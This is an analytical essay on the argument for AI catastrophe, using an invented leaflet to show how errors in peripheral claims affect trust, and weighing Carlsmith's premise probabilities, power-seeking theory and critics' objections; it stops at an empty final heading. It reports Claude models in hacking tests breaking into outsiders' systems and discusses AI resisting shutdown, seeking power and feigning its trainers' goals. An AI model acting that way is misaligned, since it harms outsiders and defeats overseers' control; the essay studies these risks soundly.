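# How Errors in Peripheral Claims Damage Trust in the Central Arguments About AI Risk

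## The argument for AI catastrophe and the claims that surround it

The argument for AI catastrophe holds that people may build artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and never regain it. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it.

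The argument for AI catastrophe is short, but people seldom encounter it by itself. Articles, talks and campaign leaflets surround it with other material, such as a year by which dangerous systems will arrive, a story about a chatbot that misbehaved, or a survey of experts. Some of that material turns out to be wrong, and readers who find a mistake differ in how much else they stop believing.

The *core argument* is the smallest set of premises that implies, or makes likely, the conclusion that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A *decorative claim* is one that a speaker adds to support that conclusion, although the conclusion would be about as likely if the claim were false. A *peripheral error* is a mistake in a decorative claim or in a minor piece of evidence.

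### The argument in five sentences

1. People will build AI systems that can plan, and that outdo humans at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend, so some systems will end up with other goals.
3. Money, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so some of those systems will try to get them.
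4. People will not manage to stop them all.
5. Humanity will lose control of its future for good.

Using "will" in every line makes the argument sound certain, which is stronger than it needs to be. The claim is that the whole chain is likely enough to worry about. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out much the same reasoning in six premises, gives each a rough probability, and calls the resulting estimate highly unstable. AI Impacts, a research group, states a similar argument in four lines.

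*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, whether or not it is malicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from tests of its own Claude models. The models were attempting hacking exercises, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems that belonged to outsiders. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discussed the first three cases and a similar one reported by British government testers. It blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On that account,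 the models pursued an assigned exercise much too single-mindedly, which is very different from seeking power.

*Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with many different goals. Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of selling as many insurance policies as possible. More computers and access to customers' bank records would help it sell more, and being turned off would stop it from selling any. A system that understood this would have a reason to resist shutdown, even if it had no desire to dominate anyone. Carlsmith points out that a capable system with bad objectives would work against the people trying to correct it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people doing so.

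The claim that some AI systems will have goals nobody intended is separate from the claim that those systems will seek power, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists them separately. A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Writers define the threshold differently, but the core argument doesn't depend on a shared definition. Carlsmith's version requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate model of what power over people would get it. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems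 in mathematics by October 2026. AI is also speeding up its own development. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) cites a finding by the nonprofit evaluator METR that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, properly expressed as probabilities over a range of dates. Someone might give AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50 percent by 2033 and 80 percent by 2045. If that person says "AGI by 2029" for short, they leave out most of the forecast and make a claim that, by their own estimate, will probably turn out wrong.

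The five sentences above contain no timeline. Carlsmith chose a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims tested, but he says the main arguments don't require the systems to arrive within any particular period. He also doesn't think the arguments require a sudden leap in ability, although other writers have treated one as essential.

People dispute every step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report says that people could lose control only if a system had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the chance. AI Impacts lists ten arguments for worrying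 about AI. One, about AI that helps people develop other dangerous technologies, does not depend on AI having misaligned goals, so a reader could reject all five sentences and still find AI alarming.

### An invented leaflet

Imagine a leaflet that a volunteer hands out at a railway station. The leaflet is fictional, and so is the incident in it.

> Companies are racing to build machines that can outthink us. Nobody knows how to make sure those machines have the goals we intend. A machine with the wrong goals has every reason to gather money and influence, and to stop us from switching it off. If we can't stop it, we lose control of our future for good. This will happen by 2029. Last winter the AI that runs a warehouse in Rotterdam locked the night manager in a cold store when he tried to shut it down. The typical AI expert says there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe us out.

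The first paragraph gives the core argument in rough form. The second adds a date, a story and a survey figure, all of which a campaigner would understandably want. A reader who thinks the danger is generations away will discard the leaflet, so it includes a specific date. The idea that a system with the wrong goals would resist shutdown is abstract, and the story of a man shivering among frozen food makes it concrete.

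The survey figure is for readers who can't judge the steps themselves and want to know what the experts think. These readers rely on *testimony*, which means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without checking it. People rely on testimony for most of what they know, and AI Impacts counts expert opinion as an argument in its own right. Its summary gives example median estimates of 0.4 to 5 percent for the probability of human extinction "or similar disempowerment", across groups such as AI researchers and forecasting experts. The leaflet uses the top of that range and leaves out the milder outcome, disempowerment.

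Even a careful version of the figure could be challenged. AI Impacts notes beside it that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have shown any with speculative events more than five years away. When AI Impacts invited readers to vote on its ten arguments, one commenter was surprised that expert opinion was rated the least compelling. Another replied that AI experts' predicted dates shift by 20 years when the question is worded slightly differently.

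Suppose a local reporter rings the warehouse and finds that the story is false. A night manager did spend forty minutes in the cold store, but that was because the door handle had frozen, and the building has no AI in it.

Readers of the leaflet who hear about this will react differently. One shrugs, having never much believed the part about the cold store. Another throws the leaflet away and from then on treats any warning about AI as more of the same, including warnings from scientists who never saw the leaflet. We can learn how common each reaction is only by studying real readers. Which reaction is *reasonable* is a separate issue, and it's hard to say anything useful about it until we separate the several questions it involves.

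### Three questions about one mistake

The conclusion still follows without the Rotterdam story, because the argument in the leaflet's first paragraph does not use it. At most, the story gave an example of a system that resisted shutdown. A reader who had other reasons to think such resistance possible still has them, and a reader who had none is back where she was before she took the leaflet. The error does not show her that AI is safe, just as a neighbour's mistaken report of a burglary does not show that the town has no burglars.

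Serious writing on the subject also contains supporting claims of this kind. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith repeats the comparison and then raises two objections. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. He still worries, because intelligent agents can transform their surroundings in pursuit of their objectives. Most of the reasoning therefore doesn't depend on the comparison.

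**Does the author still deserve belief?** The frozen door handle matters more to this question, because it shows the reader that this author will print a dramatic story without calling the warehouse to check it. The same author supplied the date and the survey figure, so the reader would be right to trust both a little less. If she looks up the 5 percent, she'll find that her doubt was justified. The kind of mistake matters too. Copying the story in good faith from a newspaper would be careless, but making it up would give her more reason to doubt everything else on the page.

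How far the damage should spread depends on why each reader accepted each part of the argument. An engineer who trains AI models has her own view on whether developers can reliably set a model's goals. She didn't get that view from the leaflet, so the leaflet's error gives her no reason to change it. The commuter next to her has no other source, so the error gives him a reason to doubt that part of the core argument, even though it has nothing to do with warehouses. The reasoning is as good as it was before, but he has weaker grounds for accepting one of its premises until he finds a better source. He could quickly find one, because Anthropic has described its own models' misbehaviour in some detail, and its account doesn't rely on the leaflet.

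Even if an argument doesn't depend on a story, a reader who learns that the story is wrong can have good reason to be less confident of the conclusion. People who defend an argument after an embarrassing mistake tend to hear a call for less confidence as a claim that the argument depends on the story.

Whether an audience will still listen is a question about people, and examining the evidence carefully won't settle it. A listener may accept that the conclusion follows and that the author made an honest mistake, and still stop paying attention because the cold store has become a joke at work and nobody wants to be the person who brings up the leaflet. An organisation that depends on public attention has good reason to care about that, but the joke isn't evidence about AI in either direction.

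Arguments about mistakes go wrong when someone answers one of these questions with the answer to another. Suppose the leaflet's author is caught in the error and replies that the case for worry never rested on Rotterdam. That's correct, but it doesn't help the commuter decide whether to believe the next leaflet. A critic who shows that the author is careless and then concludes that the machines are harmless makes the same mistake. So does a campaign manager who defends the leaflet by pointing out that donations went up the week the story ran. He may well be right about the donations, but they don't show that the author deserves trust. Most people who took a leaflet never see the reporter's correction on page eleven, so they keep listening to the author despite having a good reason to stop.

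## How to test whether the conclusion depends on a premise

It was easy to see that the leaflet's argument didn't depend on the claim about Rotterdam. Most cases are harder, and people who have spent years on AI risk still disagree about which claims the argument depends on. A *load-bearing premise* is one whose falsity would make the conclusion fail or become much less likely. To test whether a claim is load-bearing, you can delete it, suppose it's false, or replace it with a weaker claim, and then see how the conclusion changes.

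### Delete it, deny it, weaken it

The quickest test is to cross out the claim and read the rest as though the author had never written it. Without the sentence about gathering money and influence, nothing in the leaflet connects machines with the wrong goals to people losing control of their future.

Deleting a premise is an unreliable way to test whether the conclusion depends on it, because readers fill the gap without noticing. A leaflet about AI risk reads just as well without the words "If we can't stop it", because readers already assume that a machine people can easily stop isn't much of a threat. Supposing the premise is false avoids this problem. If people could always stop a misbehaving system, the catastrophe the leaflet warns about would not happen, so the conclusion depends on the premise even if the leaflet never states it.

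You have to decide exactly which claim you are denying. If the Rotterdam story is false, it follows only that one machine in one warehouse didn't lock anyone in. The much broader claim that no AI system would ever resist being switched off would hurt the argument.

Weakening a claim is a useful test when the claim combines something the argument needs with something it doesn't. If we change the leaflet's "this will happen by 2029" to "this could happen while people now alive are still around", the case for thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe is just as strong, but the case for passing a law before the next election is much weaker. A claim can therefore be unnecessary for one conclusion and essential to another, so it's worth settling which conclusion is at stake before arguing about the date.

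Sometimes a weaker premise is too weak to support the conclusion. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the power-seeking argument, gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he examines the claim that power helps with almost any goal. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. "Power would be useful to this system" is likewise a weaker claim than "this system will pursue power". The argument also needs a claim about how much power the system will pursue, since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad is right that the conclusion needs this stronger claim, though he may be wrong that the leading defences of the argument don't establish it.

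### Premises that need each other

In informal logic, premises are *linked* if they support a conclusion only when taken together, and *convergent* if each supports it separately. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) discusses a standard convergent example: a man's swimsuit is wet, his hair is plastered down and he is wearing swimming goggles, so he has been swimming. If the goggles turn out to be ski goggles, the wet swimsuit and the hair still give the conclusion some support. For a linked example, suppose that the pool closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. Together these premises show that he didn't swim there today, but neither shows it alone.

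The five sentences of the core argument are mostly linked. For example, the claim that misaligned systems will seek power doesn't support the conclusion if nobody ever builds a system capable of getting any. *Linked Argumentation* reports that the logician Douglas Walton found the distinction between linked and convergent arguments useful because a critic can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but has to deal with every line of support in a convergent one.

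This is why critics of the AI argument can disagree with each other almost completely. Thorstad lists some who doubt that anyone could build powerful enough systems by 2070, some who question whether the worst kinds of disempowerment would happen, and some who deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Only one of these groups has to be right for the argument to fail, and a defender can't answer any of them by showing that the other premises are strong.

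The material around the core argument is usually convergent. A survey of experts, a comparison with chimpanzees and a worrying laboratory test can each make someone a little more concerned, without depending on the others. If one of them turns out to be wrong, the case is slightly weaker, but the conclusion can still hold.

Vorobej's *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (1994) turned deletion into a formal test. TRUE stands for "Type Reduction Upon Elimination", and the test is to remove a premise and check whether the argument drops to a weaker type of support. Yu and Zenker object that tests like this one require philosophers to judge an argument's strength in order to map its structure, when they normally want to map the structure first. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) goes further and suggests that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter about whether they are linked or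 convergent.

Those are real problems for diagramming an argument, but they matter much less for finding out how much a conclusion weakens without a premise, because the aim there is already to measure strength. They do suggest that it is better to ask how much support a premise gives than which kind, and answering that question takes numbers.

### Six probabilities and a false anecdote

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, with 2070 as the deadline and assuming that the earlier premises are true. The short names below are Thorstad's. The right-hand column comes from a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, whom the firm Good Judgment asked about the same premises in 2023.

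| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility: people can build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives: they have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
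| 4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

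The probabilities of the six premises multiply to about 5.1 percent. Halving any one of them halves the result, to about 2.6 percent, so neither coming first nor having a low probability makes a premise matter more.

The premises differ in how far their probabilities could reasonably change. Carlsmith gives Catastrophe 95 percent, so making it certain would raise his overall estimate only to 5.4 percent. He finds Alignment Difficulty much harder to judge. Putting it at 10 percent gives an overall estimate of about 1.3 percent, and putting it at 90 percent gives about 11.6 percent. A reader with limited time should focus on premises like that one. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all of the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

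By comparison, suppose a reader put Alignment Difficulty at 40 percent partly because of the Rotterdam anecdote, and thought such a story was 1.1 times as likely to turn up if the premise was true as if it was false (a *likelihood ratio* of 1.1). To remove the story's effect, she would convert 40 percent to odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667, and divide by 1.1 to get 0.606, which is a probability of 37.7 percent. Carlsmith's total would then drop from 5.1 percent to about 4.8 percent.

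So one false story barely moves the conclusion, provided that it was weak evidence to begin with. A pile of them is different. If the reader had relied on ten independent stories, each with a ratio of 1.1, then together they would have multiplied her odds by about 2.6. Should all ten turn out to be false, her estimate for Alignment Difficulty would fall to about 20 percent and the total to about 2.6 percent. Each story was decorative, and yet losing them all costs as much as halving a premise. (This leaves aside what ten false stories would reveal about the person who told them.)

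### What became of the estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate for 2070 to more than 10 percent. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future as "double-digit". He gave no deadline for that figure, so it isn't a straightforward update of the 2070 estimate.

The superforecasters' final probability was lower than Carlsmith's, even though they gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises. The product of those three is about 42 percent for them and 21 percent for him. For the last three, it is 0.5 percent for them and 25 percent for him. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after people have built systems that are hard to align, and the largest part is about Disempowerment, where his number is eight times theirs. Someone who knew only the two totals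 might have guessed that the superforecasters doubted the technology.

The panel's six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, but its overall figure was 1 percent. This can happen when you combine a group's answers one step at a time, because the typical answers to each step don't necessarily multiply to the typical answer to the whole question. The gap is a good reason not to treat the last decimal place as meaningful.

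These numbers are out of date, and the first premise, Possibility, is no longer in much doubt. In 2021 it was reasonable to wonder whether anyone could build such systems by 2070. The mathematical results that Todd reported and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed have come since then. By 2025 Carlsmith was writing about frontier models starting to reach "increasingly superhuman levels of capability". A forecaster today would put Possibility close to 100 percent. Changing only that figure in Carlsmith's 2021 estimate raises the total from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, which now looks much too low.

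If an argument needs a premise, it still needs it after the premise has come true. The argument would fail if the premise were false, but disputing the premise is no longer a promising way to challenge the argument.

### Does multiplying make everything look unlikely?

Some people who worry about AI think this way of calculating is biased towards low answers. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, calls it the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

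Yudkowsky thinks multi-stage forecasts go wrong in several ways. The probability of each later stage should assume that the earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. If Trump wins four rounds, for example, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought. People also tend to give middling probabilities, so a forecaster can make the overall probability as low as they like by adding stages. There may also be ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the stages.

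In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares considered whether Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate depended on how many premises the argument was divided into. If you assign roughly even odds to each premise, six premises give 1 in 64, or about 1.5 percent, and three give 1 in 8. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, which made Soares suspect that the format had produced it. Soares's own estimate was 77 percent with a three-premise version of the argument and 69 percent with the six-premise version. He took the drop as a sign that the format was biasing him too.

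Carlsmith anticipated this problem. He wrote the three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and got about 5 percent, as he had with six premises. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because he was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

Carlsmith's better reply, in his exchange with Soares, is that some claims really do have many parts. If someone predicts that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. An argument should be split only where its parts are separate. Carlsmith thinks that "AI will arrive", "alignment is hard" and "we will fail and die" are separate, and that a reasonable person could be sure of one and doubtful about another.

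Working forecasters seem to agree with him about the method. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) was Yudkowsky's most scornful example, replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. It is less clear whether people can estimate them well, and one botched forecast about Trump doesn't settle that.

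Soares also pointed out that survival can be split into steps just as easily as catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously. If the probabilities of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, figures he offered only as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent, so the same method now makes catastrophe look likely.

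One way to test whether a conclusion depends on each premise is to suppose that premise false and see whether the conclusion could still hold. Carlsmith answered that humanity wouldn't certainly be doomed if it had only 15 years to prepare, and that people might also survive with a less competent research community if the problem turned out to be easy. Those steps therefore aren't strictly necessary for survival, and multiplying their probabilities overstates the danger. The same test reveals gaps in Carlsmith's own list of steps to catastrophe, because somebody without strong incentives might still build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He accepts this, calls his estimates lower bounds, and would add a percentage point or two for the routes he missed, though Soares thinks he missed much more than that.

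The dispute matters less than it might seem for finding the premises the conclusion depends on. Even if Soares is right and every one of Carlsmith's numbers is too low, halving one of them would still halve the product. The bigger worry is that the numbers don't change independently. A discovery that made alignment look easy would lower Alignment Difficulty, and probably Power-Seeking and Disempowerment too, so the product would fall by more than if only one number changed.

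### More than one route

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate covers only catastrophes in which misaligned systems seek power. It leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people and cases where misaligned systems do terrible damage without seeking power. An estimate of the risk of any AI catastrophe would also include those cases.

Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with an invented probability of 5 percent, and only the first requires AI systems to seek power. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent. If somebody proved that AI systems will never seek power, the first route would close and the total would fall to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 percent. That would remove only about a third of the overall risk. If the first route were the only one, the same proof would reduce the risk to zero.

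This works only to the extent that the routes are separate. All three need powerful AI, so if AI progress had stopped for good in 2021, all three would have closed. The conclusion still depends on any premise that every route shares, however many routes there are.

Long lists of routes deserve the same suspicion that Yudkowsky has for long lists of stages. It's easy to think of ten things that might go wrong, and ten independent routes at 5 percent each give a combined probability of about 40 percent. If half of them only restate the others, the figure is closer to 23 percent.

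## Which premises carry the argument and which do not

People fear different kinds of AI catastrophe. Some expect a single system to quickly surpass everyone and take over. Others expect many systems to each gain more influence than anyone intended. Others expect no takeover, but worry that people will hand over one decision after another until they have no say left. These scenarios rest on different premises, so an error that would defeat the argument for one may not affect the argument for another.

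### Three versions of the argument

The classic version of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs it in five steps. People can't specify exactly what they want a machine to do, and the machine may give them something else, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever its goal, the machine is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gathers resources. It may also be able to improve its own intelligence, with each improvement making the next one easier, until it is far more intelligent than people. When people notice the problem and try to shut the machine down or change its goal, it resists. The machine is by then capable enough to stop them from doing either.

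Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought a similar argument to a mass readership with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both also helped write a shorter statement of the case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI won't stop at human ability, and that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

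Carlsmith divided the power-seeking version of the argument into six premises. This version does not require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine, and it ends with people permanently losing power, whether or not they die.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is the best-known statement of the gradual version, which does not require AI to want anything. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over the work. AI Impacts lists a closely related argument, "loss of control via inferiority", in which AI becomes much better than people at making decisions. People then let it make most of them, and so lose control of a future that will probably go badly without human control.

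| Premise | Classic | Power-seeking | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes people at the work that brings power | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI systems pursue goals persistently, even in unfamiliar situations | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Those goals differ badly from what people intended | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| AI systems try to gain power over people | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
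| AI's abilities rise very fast | Needed in most tellings | Not needed | Not needed |
| People fail to take control back | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Everyone dies | Needed for the book's title | Not needed | Not needed |
| Losing control is a catastrophe even if people survive | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

All three versions depend on AI becoming very capable and on people failing to take back control. Since AI's ability is no longer much in doubt, a critic who wanted to answer all three at once would do best to show that people could take back control. Showing that AI systems won't seek power would not answer the gradual version.

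### Will AI systems pursue goals at all?

One reason to expect AI systems to have goals is commercial, since a system that can work out for itself how to achieve an objective saves its owner a lot of thinking. Training might also produce such systems by accident. Some theorists add that a system with inconsistent preferences works against itself, which gives it a reason to make those preferences consistent.

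Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that "goal-directed" covers very different things. One extreme is a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores best on a fixed measure of outcomes. Such a system has a reason to seek control of nearly everything, because nearly everything could affect its score. The other extreme is a thermostat. Systems in between could reliably bring about an outcome in ordinary circumstances without looking for strange new ways to do it. A system of that kind, working to make Walmart profitable, would make plans and study the competition, but it wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains.

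She also doubts that the pressure towards consistency always produces consistent preferences. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that something is wrong and decides to value oranges the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. Buyers also have a reason to want something milder than a maximiser if maximisers are as dangerous as the argument assumes.

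Grace wrote that if she was right, customers might mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. That prediction looks less accurate now, because the Claude models in Anthropic's hacking tests were working through many steps towards an objective when they broke into real systems. But somebody had assigned them that objective, and it had an end point. So the modest claim that people will build AI that pursues goals has come true, but the stronger claim that such AI will behave like a maximiser still needs an argument.

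### Can a very intelligent system have terrible goals?

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If intelligence brought good values with it, the thesis would be false, and both the classic and power-seeking versions of the argument would fail. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds something like the view that intelligence brings good values. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as saying that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

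The argument needs much less than the full orthogonality thesis, though. It only needs intelligence not to *guarantee* good goals, which is easy to accept because clever people can be dishonest. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a subtler objection in 2022, in one of the few academic papers on the sceptical side. They argue that the classic version uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that outgrows humanity needs general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about whether its goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower skill, finding means to a given end. If they're right, the classic version makes incompatible assumptions about the same machine. Defenders can reply that a system able to question its goals would have to judge them by values it already had, and would have no reason to arrive at ours.

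The argument also requires bad goals to be likely, and there is some evidence that they are. Thorstad collects examples from small experiments. In one, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. They rewarded a system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another system learned to open chests with keys. When it was moved to a place full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training but failed elsewhere.

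Thorstad thinks these failures are too small and too dependent on simple systems to support the conclusion. He told GPT-4o, a chatbot well short of the best available, to suppose it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Grace makes a related point about Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile", so that leaving out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace argues that you could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as a philosopher listing human values from memory might leave one out, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose.

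A chatbot's answer shows that it knows mass infection would be wrong, but the answer is weaker evidence of what a system will do while working towards a result. The Claude models broke into strangers' computers even though they could presumably have explained why that is wrong. Grace also allows that learning from examples could go badly wrong if a system understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

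The degree of misalignment also matters. As Thorstad says, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would mind. The argument depends on systems giving far too little weight to whether humans stay in charge, which the experiments with keys and tomatoes don't show.

### Would power be worth taking?

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the link between goals and power on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have:

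Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from situation s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A toy case shows the idea behind their theorem. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. In 6 of them, being switched off has the highest value. In the other 18, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

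Thorstad answers by replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three others, the highest-value state is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, so the same counting implies that most agents will choose to go there. If that's true, the danger is easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see that the ten states are really all the same, we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states.

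That is a good objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect a simpler argument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A system that fetches coffee, like the one that sells insurance policies, has a reason to stay on however many states there are. The same paper warns that punishing power-seeking during training could teach a system to seek power where nobody is looking.

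An AI that wants to stay switched on doesn't necessarily want to take control. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but Gallow adds that disempowering humans could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Grace says she would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help, but it would take too much effort to be worth considering. It might take less effort for an AI, but whether the effort would be small enough to be worthwhile is a quantitative question that the usual argument doesn't settle.

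*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the idea that power helps with most goals contains an important truth, but predicts behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits Grace's point about cost. It also means that the power-seeking premise partly depends on another premise, about whether people keep strong checks on AI systems. If they do, most goals are easier to pursue within the rules.

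### Could people take control back?

Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI can pass human ability very quickly. In the board game Go, AI took a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A system that far ahead of humans in strategy and persuasion would anticipate most attempts to control it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the argument for AI risk treats intelligence as a sort of fuel. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument doesn't need such a grand notion of intelligence. He says only that GPT-6 is more intelligent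 than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human intelligence. He also mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander is clearly right that progress hasn't stalled. His examples do less to answer the point about experiments, because a mathematician can prove a theorem without running any, while taking over a country involves many other people.

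Grace develops that side of the objection by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he has inherited the discoveries of millions of people. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society. Grace notes the obvious reply that AI systems can read what society has written down and may coordinate better than people do, so a million cooperating copies would be more worrying than one genius.

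She also runs the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, their goals don't match humanity's, and they are far more capable than any individual. Yet they haven't destroyed the world. Perhaps that's because they consist of people, who can restrain them, but then the argument about AI should include this difference as a premise.

The gradual version does rely on this premise, because it is entirely about what happens when institutions no longer need people. The best objection to this version, which AI Impacts lists, is that people already use software that makes many decisions far better than they do, and they don't seem to lose control by using it. People could also make AI systems compete for their trust, as companies do. That works as long as people can still tell which systems deserve trust and can do without the others.

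### From losing control to dying

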